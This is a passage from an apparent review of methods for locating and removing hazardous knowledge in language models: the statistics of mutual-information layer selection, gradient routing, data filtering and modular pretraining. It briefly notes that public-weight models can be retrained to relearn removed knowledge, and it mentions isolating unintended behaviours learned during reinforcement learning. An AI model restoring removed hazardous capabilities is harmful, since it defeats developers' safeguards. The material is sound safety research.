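A layer picked at random from 32 has about a 9% chance of being among the best three, so one success is weak evidence that the MI score works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the score is useful, meaning that it picks one of the best three layers in 60% of models, and a 90% chance that it is no better than random. Their 10% should rise to 42% after one success, or to 85% after three successes in five independent models.

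| Models in which the score lands in the best three | Chance of doing at least this well at random |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 9.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0007% |

Picking the single best layer is more impressive, since a random choice does so only 3% of the time. But if a researcher tries five unrelated versions of the score, with different bandwidths or text sets, the chance that at least one picks the best layer by luck is 15%, which is why the claim should be written down first.

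A random layer is also too weak a baseline, because a rule based on depth alone might quite often pick one of the best three layers. If the MI score and the depth rule were equally good and chose different layers in five models, the chance that the MI layer gave the better edit in all five would be 1 in 32.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but many open models are related. Five fine-tuned versions of one base model probably have nearly the same best layers and the same MI profile. If so, the score succeeds on all of them or on none, and the chance of succeeding on all five by luck is 9% instead of 1 in 138,000. Two of Hu and colleagues' three larger models, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, descend from Mistral-7B.

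A rough formula for the number of independent models that $n$ related ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two of them. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. Even models from different developers share an architecture and much of their web text, so the correlation is unlikely to be zero. The best evidence would come from models that differ in developer, training data and depth.

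### If no single place holds the knowledge

The knowledge may have no compact location. If a model stores its knowledge of virology evenly across 32 layers, no single layer will pass step 4, and the developer should conclude that localization has failed.

A claim that covers several layers can also meet these requirements. If it covered the MLPs of layers 5 to 9, the developer would compare an edit there with edits to random groups of five layers. Claims about larger groups are weaker. If a claim covered 16 of the 32 layers, a random group of 16 would contain half of them on average, so even a true claim would be hard to tell from chance.

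A model might also infer hazardous facts from benign ones. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues warn in *Gradient Routing* (2024) that a network might learn enough from general biology to do this, even if it was never trained on weapons-related text. No choice of location solves this, because the inference depends on knowledge the editor wants to keep. An edited model should therefore be compared with one trained without the hazardous texts. If that model scores 40% on the test questions by inference, an edit that lowers the score to 40% has done all that removal can do. An edit can meet this standard, but the model still wouldn't be safe if a score of 40% is dangerous.

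A defender of localized editing can argue that an editor needs only a place where an intervention is enough to stop the model from answering, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere or in several places. This argument is strong when a developer keeps the weights private and only has to prevent answers, provided that the edit works for every form of question. It is much weaker for a model with public weights, because anyone can retrain the model to answer again.

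Accepting this reply also removes most of the reason to use MI. Wang and Veitch describe a range of standards for localization, from showing that an edit at a place can change the behaviour to proving that the place is unique or at least necessary. They allow that useful standards may lie in between, but they see none that a location no better than a random one could meet. Where several neighbouring layers work about equally well, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments, a developer can pick one of them without estimating MI. The estimates would be worth making only if places where an edit works were rare and MI located them.

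### Fixing the location during training

Developers could avoid searching for hazardous knowledge by deciding in advance where a model will learn it. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do this called gradient routing, which limits the weights that each training text can change. For example, virology text might update only a reserved group of neurons, which the developer deletes after training.

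Their first language-model test tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees from a model with 28 million parameters. When the developer had labelled every such story, filtering them out of the training data produced the removal that best survived retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than data filtering but left the model worse at other stories.

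They then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss (average surprise per token) by 1.69 on the biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. This means the model assigned about 17% less probability to the right next token on biology and 3% less on web text. Routing can therefore localize part of a domain, but a 17% reduction is far from removal.

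The result did hold for unrouted tokens. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption: once the reserved neurons become useful for virology, they also help predict unlabelled virology text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it. Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering, because any text that a filter misses trains the whole model.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. In every layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They trained the model on Wikipedia as follows:

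- Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole network but updated only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- The remaining articles trained the network in the usual way, because some of them might contain biology that the labels had missed.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles from the training data, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The first three columns below show how much less computing power an ordinary training run would need to reach the same loss. These values should be high for biology and low for everything else.

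| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General knowledge (%) | Biology tokens needed to relearn (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 | 92 |
| Routing | 99 | 38 | 5 | 92 |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the computing power they saved to train on more general text. Routing removed the most biology and harmed neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. But it harmed them considerably more than the weak filter did, for a small gain in removal, so it isn't the best choice for every purpose. The relearning figures are more encouraging for routing, because a model edited with RMU after ordinary training needed only 13 million tokens to recover its biology, about a seventh as many as the routed model needed.

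Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, the finished model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. Larger models leaked less, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters. The experiments measured loss on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge because models this small are too weak for meaningful WMDP scores. The researchers expect that an attacker could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

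In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small separate MLP to each layer for each of four domains, including virology and cybersecurity. Switching off a domain's modules produced nearly the same model as filtering that domain out of the training data, and the gap stayed small as the models grew. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering needed five runs. Turning a module back up from zero restored performance in its domain to the normal level without changing general performance, so the claimed location passes causal tests of both removing and restoring the knowledge.

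Routing again did better when labels were missing. When only half of the training data had labels, the routed model had as much knowledge of the removed domains as an ordinary model has 60% of the way through training. For the filtered model, the figure was 85%. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They also accept that a clean separation may be impossible where hazardous and useful capabilities overlap heavily.

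Routing could also improve the test of MI. Researchers could route virology text to modules in two or three chosen layers, block it from changing any other weights, and check whether an MI score identifies those layers. Planting a whole domain is closer to the real problem than planting email addresses or birthdays.

None of this helps with a model already trained in the usual way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to existing models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model gets two adapters, small sets of extra weights. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, the update changes only the adapter that the developer will later remove. That can isolate what the model learns from then on, but any virology it learned in pre-training remains in the original weights, where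 an editor still has to find it.
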